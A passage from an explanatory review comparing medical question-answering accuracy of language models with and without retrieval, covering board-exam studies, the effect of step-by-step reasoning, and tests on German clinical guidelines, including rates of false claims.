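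A trial on 46 practice questions had looked far more promising, with 71.7% correct using retrieval against 56.5% from memory. That is a difference of only seven answers, and the retrieval score was the best result from a large search over settings. The embedding model that produced it was not the best on the 350 questions.

Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the textbook with the review book's own answer explanations and used a stronger embedding model. Llama 3 8B averaged 70% on samples of the same questions, 13 points more than with the textbook. Qwen3-8B, a newer model that reasons before it answers, scored 67% from memory, 84% when it had to find the explanation, and 90% when it was given the right one in its prompt. Each explanation was written for a particular question, so these scores show an upper limit for a corpus that closely matches the test, and no hospital has such a corpus.

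### One model on five tests

Three of the studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, which allows a comparison across different questions with the same reader model. The figures are for ordinary retrieval, and those from Nourbakhsh and colleagues are for the PubMed corpus.

| Questions | Study | From memory | With retrieval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology board questions | Tarabanis and colleagues | 24.9% | 57.5% | +32.6 points |
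| Dermatology records | Kim and colleagues | 44.2% | 52.4% | +8.2 |
| Five exam sets | Kim and colleagues | 53.9% | 56.0% | +2.1 |
| *JAMA* cases | Kim and colleagues | 55.1% | 54.8% | −0.3 |
| Three exam sets | Nourbakhsh and colleagues | 82.8% | 80.9% | −1.9 |

For the same model, the gain from retrieval falls steadily as the closed-book score rises, as the gain formula predicts. A model's closed-book score on the questions at hand is therefore a better guide than its size or general reputation to whether retrieval will help.

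The pattern is based on five tests that used different corpora and prompts. It also partly reflects flaws in the closed-book scores, because an unusually low score, such as Llama's in cardiology, tends to rise when the prompt changes in any way, and an inflated one tends to fall.

The same reasoning explains why even a model as strong as GPT-5.2 could gain so much from retrieval on the rare cases in Lee and colleagues' study, which it was unlikely to remember.

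### Reasoning before answering

Studies disagree partly because they differ in how the model answers from memory. In the MedQA test by Sultana and colleagues, the gain from retrieval almost disappeared when Llama3-Med42-8B reasoned step by step from memory. Reasoning and retrieval seem to correct the answers to many of the same questions. With passages in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning changed accuracy from 60.2% to 60.3% in one set-up and from 59.1% to 57.1% in another.

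Retrieval still had a practical advantage in speed. Working through the 1,273 questions step by step from memory took 53 minutes on a single graphics card. The best retrieval set-up, in which the model answered without reasoning first, took 14 minutes and scored slightly higher. For a clinic that runs a small model on its own computer, that could be reason enough to use retrieval.

Their other model, Gemma 3, gained less from retrieval. It scored 55.9% from memory and between 53.7% and 58.8% in the 16 retrieval set-ups, four of which did worse than memory. Buskila's small models showed no reliable gain on the same questions, perhaps partly because their corpus came from a different country's exam instead of the textbooks that accompany MedQA.

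MIRAGE used step-by-step reasoning both with and without retrieval, which helps to explain why retrieval changed its exam scores so little. Studies that compare retrieval with an immediate answer from memory will tend to report larger gains, but that comparison is becoming less useful because many recent models reason before answering by default.

### Questions about a single guideline

Retrieval most clearly beats memory when the question is what a particular document recommends. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, wrote 85 questions on two German guidelines, one on narrowed neck arteries and one on acute stroke. Two specialists graded the written answers without knowing which model produced each one.

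| GPT-4o-mini | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 20.0% | 47.1% | 32.9% |
| With five retrieved passages | 57.6% | 27.1% | 15.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with retrieval, at 70.6% correct, but Vach and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini without retrieval. They attributed 80% of the four models' wrong answers to the search. Some retrieved passages concerned the wrong procedure, such as surgery instead of a stent, and text extraction had made some tables unreadable.

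A better retriever might have prevented some of these errors. On a separate set of test questions, the system's embedding model placed the right passage in its top five 74.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for BM25. The gap could be due to chance, and the test may favour BM25, which ranks passages by matching words. A language model wrote each question from the right passage, so the two probably shared many words.

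Vollmer and colleagues ran a more careful comparison using a German guideline for mouth cancer. Five models each answered 50 questions with and without the guideline. The search returned five passages and found the right section for 92% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 graded each answer from 1 to 5 against the guideline's recommendation and marked whether the answer contained a false or invented claim.

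| Model | Gain in accuracy (scale of 1 to 5) | 95% interval | Answers with a false claim, from memory | With the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +0.94 | 0.58 to 1.30 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +0.86 | 0.50 to 1.22 | 64% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.72 | 0.36 to 1.08 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.36 | −0.01 to 0.72 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | +0.30 | −0.07 to 0.66 | 28% | 4% |

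As in the exam studies, the stronger models gained less accuracy, and for DeepSeek and GPT-5 the gain could be due to chance. The scale also stops at 5, which leaves good models little room to improve, since GPT-5 averaged 4.48 with the guideline. But false claims fell sharply for every model. A multiple-choice exam would not measure this benefit, because only the chosen letter is scored.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. In an earlier round of the same study, human experts marked false claims in only 1.3% to 10.0% of the closed-book answers from the four open models, while the automatic grader marked 26% to 64%. The prompt also asked for recommendation grades "where possible", which could lead a model without the guideline to make them up. The grading was not blind in practice, because the human experts were right 98.5% of the time when Vollmer and colleagues asked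 them to guess which answers had used the guideline. The automatic grader may have picked up the same cues.

The answers with retrieval were also shorter, averaging 264 words compared with 484 without it, so they had fewer chances to include mistakes. The difference in false claims remained after adjustment for length.

The guideline's specialised content explains these gains better than its recency does, because it dates from March 2021 and every model had years of later text to learn from. A third of the questions were about details such as the grade of a recommendation, which probably appear in few places outside the guideline. The guideline was also the answer key, so a model could give sound advice from another country's guideline and still lose marks. The test therefore measures how well a system reports one document, which is what a doctor who has to follow that document needs.

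In the Yale study, by contrast, retrieval did not make GPT-4o's free-text answers more factual. Part of the reason is probably that Vollmer and colleagues searched a single 156-page document, while Kim and colleagues searched millions of passages and got back mostly irrelevant ones.
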